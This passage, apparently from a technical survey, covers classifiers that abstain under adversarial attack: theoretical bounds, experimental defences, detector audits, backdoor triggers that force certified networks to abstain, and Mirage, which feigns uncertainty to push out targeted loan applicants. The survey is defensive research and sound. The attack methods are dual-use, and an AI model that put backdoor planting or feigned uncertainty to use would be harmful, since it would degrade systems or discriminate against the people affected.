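| Supervised, distance rule | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, distance rule with deletions | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-supervised, linear | 8.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-supervised, distance rule | 14.3% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Self-supervised, distance rule with deletions | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |

In 512 dimensions, the attacker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success against an image whose nearest wrong-class example is even 5% farther away than τ. Nearly all the successful attacks behind the 33.4% and 26.2% errors must therefore have involved images with a wrong-class example closer than that, which is why the errors are so far above a bound like 10⁻³⁴. Deleting training examples near another class removed most of these targets.

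The result for supervised training is impressive because the classifier still labelled 92.6% of ordinary images correctly. The classifier with self-supervised training gained its security by withholding half of its answers. In both cases the attacker moved the features directly along a random line, so the experiments do not measure resistance to an attacker who alters pixels. The journal version, *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023), still assumes that the attacker can move features an arbitrary distance.

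### An attacker who can submit anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the restriction on direction as well. Their attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier, and can replace any number of test inputs with anything. The classifier labels each input positive or negative.

They assume that a fixed rule from a known family of classifiers determines the true label of every input, including replaced ones. The VC dimension, d, measures the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the family's members can label in every possible way. For classifiers that label the points inside an interval on a line as positive, d is 2.

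Abstention is necessary because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it over and over, which gives a classifier that always answers an error rate of 100%. A detector that judges each input separately has the same weakness, because the attacker needs only one misclassified input that the detector accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the system all the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to answer.

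Intervals show why this helps. If some training examples are positive, the only doubtful regions are the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones, and abstaining there prevents all errors. If every training example is negative, the hidden interval could be inside any gap between neighbouring examples. A classifier that abstained in every gap would refuse almost all new inputs, including ordinary ones. If it answered "negative" in every gap instead, the attacker could put all the test inputs inside the hidden interval and make every answer wrong.

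If the system can see the test inputs before it answers, it can abstain in any gap that contains more than k of them and answer "negative" elsewhere. The hidden interval lies within a single gap, so the system makes at most k errors. More than k ordinary inputs seldom fall in the same gap, so the system rarely abstains on them.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other families of classifiers:

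1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those the system still plans to answer.
3. Abstain wherever the two classifiers disagree, then search again. Stop when no such classifier exists.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The true rule is in the family and agrees with h on the training examples, so when the search ends, the answers the system gives can differ from the true rule on at most a share ε of the test inputs. The system never abstains on a training example, so it seldom abstains on ordinary test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

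With n training examples and n test inputs, two quantities are at most ε* with probability at least 1 − δ. They are the error rate on the test inputs, and the share of the original inputs, before any replacement, on which the system would abstain. The bound is

ε* = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 7.6%. The system may abstain on every replaced input, so an attacker who replaced 30% of the inputs could make it abstain on up to 37.6%.

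Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. For some families, the error rate plus the abstention rate must be at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Reducing the total tenfold can therefore require a hundred times as many training examples.

The guarantee is of little use for large neural networks, because a network that can fit any labelling of its n training images has a VC dimension of at least n, so the formula gives more than 1. When noise makes even the best classifier in the family err on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%.

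### Putting a price on abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) improves the bound by returning to Chow's approach, with a penalty of 1 per error and α per abstention. Its algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst possible penalty across all classifiers in the family that fit the training data. It does not need information about which inputs the attacker replaced.

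Consider the interval problem again, with only negative training examples and 100 test inputs. One gap contains 40 of them, and 60 other gaps contain one each. With α = 0.1, the worst-case average cost depends on where the system abstains:

| Where the system abstains | Cost of abstaining | Worst cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| In every gap | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
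| Only in the crowded gap | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A classifier that abstains in every gap abstains whenever the training data leave the label undetermined. Kalai and Kanade warn that a classifier following this natural rule can abstain on every test input, even without an attack. The same objection applies to the criterion in *Exactness at Inference*, which would withhold any answer the data do not settle.

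With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost of their method is at most

α × (share of inputs replaced) + [2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]/n

The first term is the loss the system would incur by abstaining on exactly the inputs the attacker replaced. For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.64%. If the attacker replaces 5% of the inputs and α = 0.1, the total is 1.1%.

Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the second term shrinks in proportion to d/n, which is faster than √(d/n). This is consistent with the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, which applies to the sum of errors on the test inputs and abstentions on ordinary inputs, because Kalai and Kanade minimise the total loss on the test inputs alone.

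### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr considers the standard attacker, who may make any change to an input up to a fixed distance ε. A detector is robust on an input if it classifies the clean version correctly and either classifies correctly or abstains on every altered version within ε. Abstaining on the clean version counts as an error.

The theorem states that any such detector can be converted into a classifier that always answers and is at least as robust against changes up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

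1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and return the class of that point. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε/2, and the detector is robust on that image. A search within ε/2 of the altered image for a point the detector accepts must succeed, because the clean image is such a point. Any other point the search finds is at most ε from the clean image, so the detector still gives it the correct class.

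Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111. If noise flips one to four digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can tell that something is wrong. If noise flips only one or two, the result is still closer to the original codeword, so the receiver can also correct it. In general, such codes can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct.

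Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector abstains if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of the input a different class from the input. When an image is altered by ε, the point halfway between the clean and altered versions is within ε/2 of both. The robust classifier gives this point the correct class, so if it gives the altered image another class, the detector abstains. The argument needs a halfway point to exist, as it does for the usual distances between images.

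This detector abstains near the decision boundary, the region the zoNNscan index is meant to identify. It searches for the worst nearby point, whereas zoNNscan averages over random ones. The detector's guarantee holds only if the classifier is already robust at half the distance. The detector also abstains on clean images close to the boundary, so its accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

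Both constructions require an exhaustive search of the region around an input, which is intractable for a neural network. An efficient detector could therefore exist where no efficient classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this matters much in practice, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can achieve 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. The conversion uses no extra data, so he argues that a claim about a detector deserves as much scepticism as the equivalent claim about a classifier.

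Doubling the distance can still be useful. The CIFAR-10 classifier he used for comparison had a robust accuracy of 85% against changes of 2/255 per pixel and 79% against 4/255. By the converse theorem, adding abstention could raise the 79% to 85%, given unlimited computing time.

### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy, he estimated a minimum by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. He compared each detector's robust accuracy with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any available in 2022.

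Miller and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of at least 75% for their CIFAR-10 detector against changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half that long. On ImageNet, the results in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* implied 76% robust accuracy against changes of 5/255 per pixel, where the comparison classifier reached 30%. Another detector was supposed to withstand changes to MNIST images larger than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often substitute a real image of another digit.

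These results arose mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, which did not try to avoid detection. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

The comparison classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained only on the standard training images. Better classifiers would narrow the gaps, so the count of 12 describes the field in 2022 and could change. A classifier would need 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 to make the claim for Miller and colleagues' detector unremarkable.

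The same check applies to zoNNscan. On the convolutional MNIST network, the average scores imply a threshold at which false alarms and missed attacks add up to at most 38%. Robust accuracy would then be at least 62% minus the ordinary error rate. That would not be a breakthrough, since the audit's MNIST classifier reached 94% against changes of 0.25 per pixel. Jaouen and Le Merrer also used a fixed attack, so the 62% is not a worst-case figure.

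Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness for each accepted answer, closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% against changes of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

### What abstention costs on clean inputs

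Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, fix a decision boundary between two classes and vary only the region in which the classifier abstains. They define two error rates:

- Nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining.

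Enlarging the abstention region always raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error. In the added region, the classifier abstains on clean inputs it would have classified correctly, which counts as nominal error. It also abstains on attacked inputs it would have misclassified, which does not count as adversarial error.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 0, and the classifier abstains on inputs within a distance g of it. An attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class.

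| g | Clean inputs: wrong | Clean inputs: abstentions | Nominal error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 6.7% |

Nominal error more than triples, although wrong answers on clean inputs become much rarer. Greater security therefore reduces the number of useful answers without making the answers given less reliable.

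The theorem's claim that both error rates change strictly holds only if some clean and some attacked inputs fall in the added region. If no natural input ever falls there, abstaining there does not raise the error rate on clean inputs. The trade-off is therefore a reason to be cautious about abstaining near the boundary between overlapping classes, but not far from all natural data.

### Why the results are compatible

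The theorems differ in what the attacker may do, in which label is correct after an attack, and in how they count abstention on clean inputs.

| Work | What the attacker may do | Correct label after the attack | Abstention on a clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | Move features any distance in a random subspace | The original label | A separate rate |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Replace test inputs with anything | The new input's own label | A separate bound |
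| Kalai and Kanade | Replace test inputs with anything | The new input's own label | A cost of α |
| Tramèr | Make any change up to a fixed distance | The original label | A full error |
| Al Makdah and colleagues | Change the distribution of inputs in any way | The original label | A full nominal error |

Tramèr's conversion works because the classifier only has to search for the clean input within ε/2 of the altered one. In the setting of Balcan and colleagues, the clean input could be at any distance in any direction. If the classifier were given the attacker's random line, it could search along that line for an accepted point and return that point's class, which would usually be correct. The large advantage of abstention therefore depends on the classifier not being given the line.

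The distance rule has no such advantage against an attacker who can choose the direction, because that attacker can move the features straight toward the nearest training example of a wrong class. Moving them only slightly more than r − τ brings them within the threshold. In the example where τ is half of r, this is about half the distance between the input and the wrong-class example.

Goldwasser and colleagues can allow unlimited changes because the correct label in their setting is that of the changed input. If an attacker replaces a 3 with a genuine 8, the correct answer is 8. In Tramèr's setting it is still 3, so no useful detector could withstand unlimited changes. Goldwasser and colleagues' system can also abstain on a suspicious cluster of test inputs, whereas Tramèr's detector evaluates each input separately.

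The same classifier can look more or less secure depending on how we count abstentions. The self-supervised network with deletions was wrong under attack on 3.1% of images, but it abstained on 49.9% of clean ones. By Tramèr's definition, which counts abstaining on a clean image as an error, its robust error would be between 49.9% and 53.0%. The robust error of the supervised network with deletions would be at most 8.1%.

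Heinzler studies a setting where only abstentions on natural inputs count as abstention errors. The learner cannot calculate its abstention error in this setting, because it is never told which inputs were natural. An operator who wants to know how often a deployed system refuses legitimate users has the same problem, and needs a separate sample of inputs known to be clean.

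## What experiments show about abstention and security

Al Makdah and colleagues proved that abstaining on more inputs near a boundary lowers adversarial error and raises nominal error. Experiments show how large each effect is on real images. The experimental results mean little unless we know what the attacker could change, how often the classifier abstained on clean inputs, and whether the attack took the abstention rule into account.

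### Abstaining near a robust boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network abstain on every input within γ of a decision boundary, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly in a deep network, so their classifier runs an adversarial attack on each input and abstains if a change smaller than γ alters the predicted class.

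Their theorem uses a signed margin, which is an input's distance to the nearest boundary, counted as positive if the network classifies the input correctly and negative if it does not. Let F(t) be the share of clean inputs with a signed margin below t, and let ε be the largest change the attacker may make. Then

natural error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

Natural error is what Al Makdah and colleagues call nominal error, so it includes abstentions. The second line holds because changing an input by ε changes its signed margin by at most ε. The classifier answers wrongly instead of abstaining only if the altered input is more than γ past the boundary, so the original input had a signed margin below ε − γ.

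In the experiment, ε was 8/255. The last column applies the theorem to the measured natural errors.

| γ | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 37.1% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 22.9% |

The first row slightly exceeds its limit because the classifier's own search sometimes misses a nearby boundary, which makes the estimate of F too low. The other two rows are well below their limits, perhaps partly because the test was weak. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked this classifier with one standard method and did not report results for attacks designed to avoid abstention, so the true adversarial error could be as high as the limit.

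At γ = 4/255, half the attacker's range, this is the detector from Tramèr's converse theorem. If the detector's search were exact, an attacker could not obtain a wrong answer for any of the 62.9% of images that the classifier answers correctly. Without abstention, the same network withstood the attack on 49.1% of images. This gain requires the classifier to abstain on 30% of clean images and to run an attack on every input before answering.

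### Learning where to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks to choose their own abstention region, a method they call Combined Abstention Robustness Learning, or CARL. The network has an additional "abstain" class. On clean images, training rewards only the correct class. On attacked images, it rewards either the correct class or abstention. One version of the loss for an attacked image is

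−log(probability of the correct class + probability of abstaining)

If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is 0.11, compared with 2.3 if only the correct class counted. A second version multiplies the two negative logarithms. A weight λ sets how much attacked images count relative to clean ones.

Laidlaw and Feizi designed their six attacks on CARL to take abstention into account. Each attack searched for an image that the network would misclassify without abstaining, and the researchers counted an image as an error if any of the six succeeded on it.

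| CARL version | Clean: correct | Clean: abstains | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| First loss, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Second loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Second loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The results in the last two rows are close to those of the boundary rule, with 1.5 to 3 points more correct answers at a similar adversarial error. CARL's advantage is probably larger, because it faced stronger attacks. In the third row, the best single attack succeeded on 22.3% of images and the worst on 10.2%, so testing with only one attack would have made the defence look considerably better. CARL also needs only one run of the network per input.

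Both methods usually abstained on images of pure noise. The boundary rule abstained on 94% of them at γ = 4/255 and on all of them at 8/255. Three of the four CARL networks in the table abstained on at least 99.9%, but the one that rarely abstained on clean images never abstained on noise. Noise images therefore lay close to a boundary of the adversarially trained network, unlike the distant inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Nobody had altered the noise to avoid abstention.

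### Teaching low confidence beyond the attack

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered images with high confidence, but only up to the size of change used in training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, taught the network to lose confidence as the change grows, so that a confidence threshold could reject larger or different changes. For an image altered by δ, the network learns to output

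λ × (certainty in the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probabilities for all classes)

where λ = (1 − δ/ε)¹⁰ for changes up to ε and 0 for larger ones. With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 100% on the clean image, 41% at a tenth of ε and 10% at half of ε. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, so the network still learns to classify those confidently.

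This also removes a contradiction in standard adversarial training. If two images of different classes are closer together than ε, standard adversarial training requires the classifier to be highly confident in both classes at the same points. Stutz and colleagues prove, for a two-point example, that it must then misclassify one of the two, while their method can classify both correctly.

The researchers set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejected at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly. The attacks targeted the abstention rule by searching for wrong answers with high confidence. The researchers used seven attacks with many random starting points and counted an image as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table compares the method with standard adversarial training with the same option to abstain.

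| What the attacker may change | SVHN: standard | SVHN: calibrated | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Every pixel by 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| All pixels, Euclidean length up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| All pixels, changes adding up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
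| Ten pixels by any amount | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| A border three pixels wide | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| A noise image, to raise confidence | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows how often the classifier accepted an image that began as noise, and the other rows show the error rate under attack. The calibrated network did much better on most attacks unseen in training, but an attacker limited to small changes in every pixel still usually succeeded on CIFAR-10. The error rate of 92.4% for changes of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 is too high to support the claim in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) that the method reliably rejects altered inputs.

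On clean CIFAR-10 images, the calibrated network's error rate was 10.1% without abstention and 6.7% with it, while standard adversarial training with abstention had an error rate of 15.5%. These figures imply that the calibrated network abstained on about 5% of clean images. CARL's first version abstained about as rarely. Against the kind of attack used in training, neither method had a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than standard adversarial training in the same study. Laidlaw and Feizi reduced this error rate substantially only by abstaining on 30% or more of clean images.

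Stutz and colleagues also tested two detectors based on distances between features, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID uses the distances to an input's neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.4% of the altered noise images and the LID detector only 0.1%. On real images with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, their error rates were 94.1% and 99.0%. Detection by distance therefore worked well on images that began as noise but gave almost no protection against small changes to real images.

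The results also depended on how thoroughly the researchers searched for errors. On SVHN, the best single attempt fooled the calibrated network on 23.6% of images, but all the attempts together fooled it on 39.1%. For a network with standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack. The large gap between the calibrated network's two figures also means that a more thorough search might find more errors.

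Many published detectors have lost most of their reported protection when other researchers re-evaluated them, which fits the results of Tramèr's audit.

### Sampling around an input in aerospace

Aviation regulators limit how often a component may fail. For failures that must be extremely improbable, the limit is about one in a billion per hour of operation. No existing method is precise enough to show that a large neural network meets such a limit. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose in *DEM* to assess each output separately and send doubtful ones to a person.

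Their DNN Enable Monitor takes 1,000 random points from a cube around the input and counts how many receive the same class as the input. If the count is above a threshold, the monitor accepts the answer. Like Cao and Gong's vote, it compares labels, so it can catch adversarial examples in narrow pockets that zoNNscan would miss.

Katz and colleagues chose the cube size and threshold for each class by trying many combinations on clean and adversarial examples, giving more weight to catching adversarial ones. They considered cubes with radii of up to 0.15, while the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005. Random samples rarely cross a boundary at a moderate distance. Larger cubes address this problem, but they can also reach other classes around an ordinary image.

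The table gives the average over the ten CIFAR-10 classes for two networks. It includes only clean images that the networks classified correctly.

| Network and monitor | Flags clean images | Catches adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, DEM | 27% | 93% |
| ResNet, LID | 21% | 48% |
| VGG-16, DEM | 27% | 91% |
| VGG-16, LID | 13% | 39% |

The averages combine classes with very different results. On the ResNet, DEM flagged 1% of clean frog images but 49% of clean cat images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the overall results do not meet aerospace standards.

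The comparison of DEM with LID, which Katz and colleagues describe as the state of the art, is also less impressive than it seems, because Stutz and colleagues had already found that LID gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. Katz and colleagues calibrated and tested DEM with the same kind of attack, and they report no attack designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about DEM could look for an image whose neighbours mostly share its wrong class. Cao and Gong's vote became less effective when the attacker moved images farther past the boundary.

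With a false-alarm rate of 27%, the monitor would flag about 268 clean inputs for each attack if one input in 1,000 were adversarial. Katz and colleagues also describe a version with two thresholds, which accepts inputs with high counts, marks those with low counts as adversarial and sends only the rest to a person. They aimed for at least 80% of the marked inputs to be adversarial, but their calculation assumes that attacks are as common as clean inputs. Where attacks are rare, nearly all the marked inputs would be clean.

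### When refusal is the whole defence

A defence can also look good just because the system refuses to answer. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when testing a privacy defence. Their attacker tries to reconstruct the face of someone in a classifier's training data by submitting artificial images and observing how small changes affect the predicted name. The defence makes many noisy copies of each submitted image and returns the name that the network predicts most often for them.

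This kind of classifier often abstains when the vote is close. In this test, Jin and colleagues made it always return a label, because abstention alone might otherwise have stopped the attack, a defence they call "trivial". At one noise level, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21% without any abstentions, while accuracy stayed at 98.4%. In a separate experiment, which required a mathematical guarantee for each answer, they allowed abstention and reported a rate of at most 8.1%.

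The same concern applies even though always requiring an answer would defeat the purpose of testing an abstaining classifier. For comparison, suppose a system uses Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarially trained network without a boundary rule and turns away a random 30% of users before looking at their inputs. If those users cannot try again, adversarial error falls from 50.9% to 35.6%, about the same as the 35.8% for the CARL network that abstained on 30% of clean images.

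CARL and the lottery differ on clean images: CARL answered 68% of them correctly and 2% incorrectly, while the lottery would answer 54% correctly and 16% incorrectly. CARL therefore chose well which clean images to answer, but its adversarial error alone does not show this. At higher abstention rates, CARL also beats the lottery under attack. When it abstained on 46.5% of clean images, its adversarial error was 12.1%, compared with 27.2% for a lottery with the same abstention rate.

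### Malware that changes over time

Abstention has a different purpose when the data change but nobody is attacking the abstention rule. Malware authors keep altering their programs to escape detection, so new samples gradually become less like a classifier's training data, which security researchers call concept drift. The cause is hostile, but unlike adversarial examples in most experiments, the new programs do not have to stay within a small distance of an old one.

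*Transcending Transcend* (2020) proposes Transcendent, a system that quarantines programs for expert analysis when a malware classifier is likely to misclassify them. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new example is compared with earlier ones. The paper reports that Transcendent outperformed existing approaches and worked with several classifiers and types of malware.

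Quarantining unfamiliar programs for expert analysis is a more natural use of abstention than stopping small, deliberate changes. A new kind of malware may be unlike the training data, and an expert can supply a correct label for later training. But good results on drifting samples do not show that the system would withstand an attacker who designed a program to look typical. Quarantine also depends on having enough experts to review the samples, so an attacker has a reason to submit more than they can handle.

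### Attacks that force abstention

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies attackers who want the classifier to abstain. They target a system with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel would alter the predicted class. The certifier calculates upper and lower limits for each logit over all such changes. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limit for every other class, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

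The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a chosen pattern called a trigger. In these experiments, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image. Lorenz and colleagues tested two ways to plant it:

- An attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest supplier, adds a penalty whenever the certifier could approve an image with the trigger.
- An attacker who can only contribute data adds images with the trigger and random labels, equal to 1% of the training set. The network cannot learn a consistent class for such images, so its logits tend to be close together and the proof fails.

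The table shows how often the certifier forced MNIST networks to abstain. Each row is for networks trained to be certifiable at that row's value of ε.

| ε | Clean images, no attack | Trigger, attacker controls training | Trigger, 1% extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 38.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.02 | 2.7% | 85.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.03 | 3.6% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| 0.04 | 4.3% | 89.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 79.5% | 6.4% |

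On clean images, the attacked networks' abstention rates were within half a point of those in the first column, and their accuracy hardly changed. An owner who tested only clean images would therefore not detect the attack. Lorenz and colleagues found that existing backdoor defences had little or no effect.

A certificate guarantees only that small changes would not alter the network's answer, which may still be wrong. Across the five networks with the extra data, average accuracy on images with the trigger was only 8.8%, but the certifier approved an average of 61% of these images, so it must have approved a wrong class for more than half of them. The low figures at the bottom of the last column therefore do not mean that those networks resisted the attack.

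The harm from forced abstention depends on the fallback. If a is the abstention rate, the average cost per input is

cost of the classifier + a × cost of the fallback

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a network to classify an image. If the network takes one unit of time per image and a person classifies each image it abstains on, the average time per image is 37 units at an abstention rate of 3.6% and 831 at 83%. If only a tenth of inputs carried the trigger, the average would still be about 116 units, three times the usual 37.

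Anyone can make a cautious classifier abstain on their own input by submitting noise, which often harms nobody else. Forced abstention is more serious when other people depend on the input or share the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a road sign that makes every passing self-driving car hand control to its driver. In another example, an attacker hides a trigger in a software library that many apps use. An app store's malware classifier then abstains on all those apps, and the human reviewers cannot keep up.

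These attacks require influence over both the training and the inputs. They show that the abstention rate on clean data does not predict the rate under attack. The guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this, since their system may abstain on every input the attacker replaces, but someone still has to handle the unanswered inputs.

### Feigned uncertainty

The operator of a system can also abuse abstention. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its classifier uncertain about them, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon. The lender disadvantages these applicants deliberately, whereas Jones and colleagues had found that confidence thresholds can disadvantage some groups by accident.

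The attack, called Mirage, trains an existing network a little further. Outside the targeted group, training continues as usual. Inside it, the network learns to give the correct class a probability of

e + (1 − e)/C

and each other class (1 − e)/C, where C is the number of classes and e is a small constant. With 20 classes and e = 0.15, the correct class gets 19% and each of the others about 4%. The network still predicts the correct class, so an auditor who checks only accuracy sees nothing wrong, but a confidence threshold leads to abstention.

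Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The auditor groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If a well-calibrated network assigns 19% confidence to each of 100 predictions, about 19 of them should be correct. If 90 are correct, the network's confidence is far too low.

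The institution may not want to reveal its network, and it could lie about the network's outputs. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The institution commits to one network, then proves that this network produced the confidences on the auditor's reference data and that the mismatch in every bin is below a public limit. The proof must cover the mismatch because the false uncertainty is part of the network's weights, so running the network correctly would still produce it.

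The researchers tested Mirage on two image datasets and two datasets of personal records. Before and after the attack, they measured the average mismatch, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged over all predictions.

| Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in the group | Average mismatch | Mismatch in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willows, among pictures of 20 kinds of object | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.58 |
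| White men, in photographs used to estimate age | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Young loan applicants with low credit scores who want to improve their homes | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Married people in professional jobs, in records used to predict income | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.09 |

The mismatch in the targeted bin is a more useful measure than the average mismatch, because a small group has little effect on the average. If willows made up 1% of the reference data, changing the network's confidence on willows alone could raise the average mismatch by at most 0.02. The actual increase was 0.12, so the extra training probably also disturbed the network's confidence on other images. A more careful institution might avoid that side effect.

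The results on the loan and income data are less clear. An auditor who tolerated a mismatch of 0.1 in any bin would miss the attack on the income data. With a stricter limit, the auditor would catch it but could also fail networks that no one had manipulated, since poor calibration often has other causes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of abuse. The institution can also choose a larger e, which makes the attack harder to detect but separates the targeted group less cleanly from everyone else.

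The check works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed members of that group from the data, Mirage became much harder to detect. The auditor therefore needs some idea of whom the institution might want to exclude.

The time and communication that the proof requires also limit its use. It took less than a second for each personal record, but 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication for each face photograph. At that rate, checking 1,000 photographs one after another would take almost four days. The auditor also needs the correct label for every reference example, but nobody knows whether an applicant who never received a loan would have repaid it.
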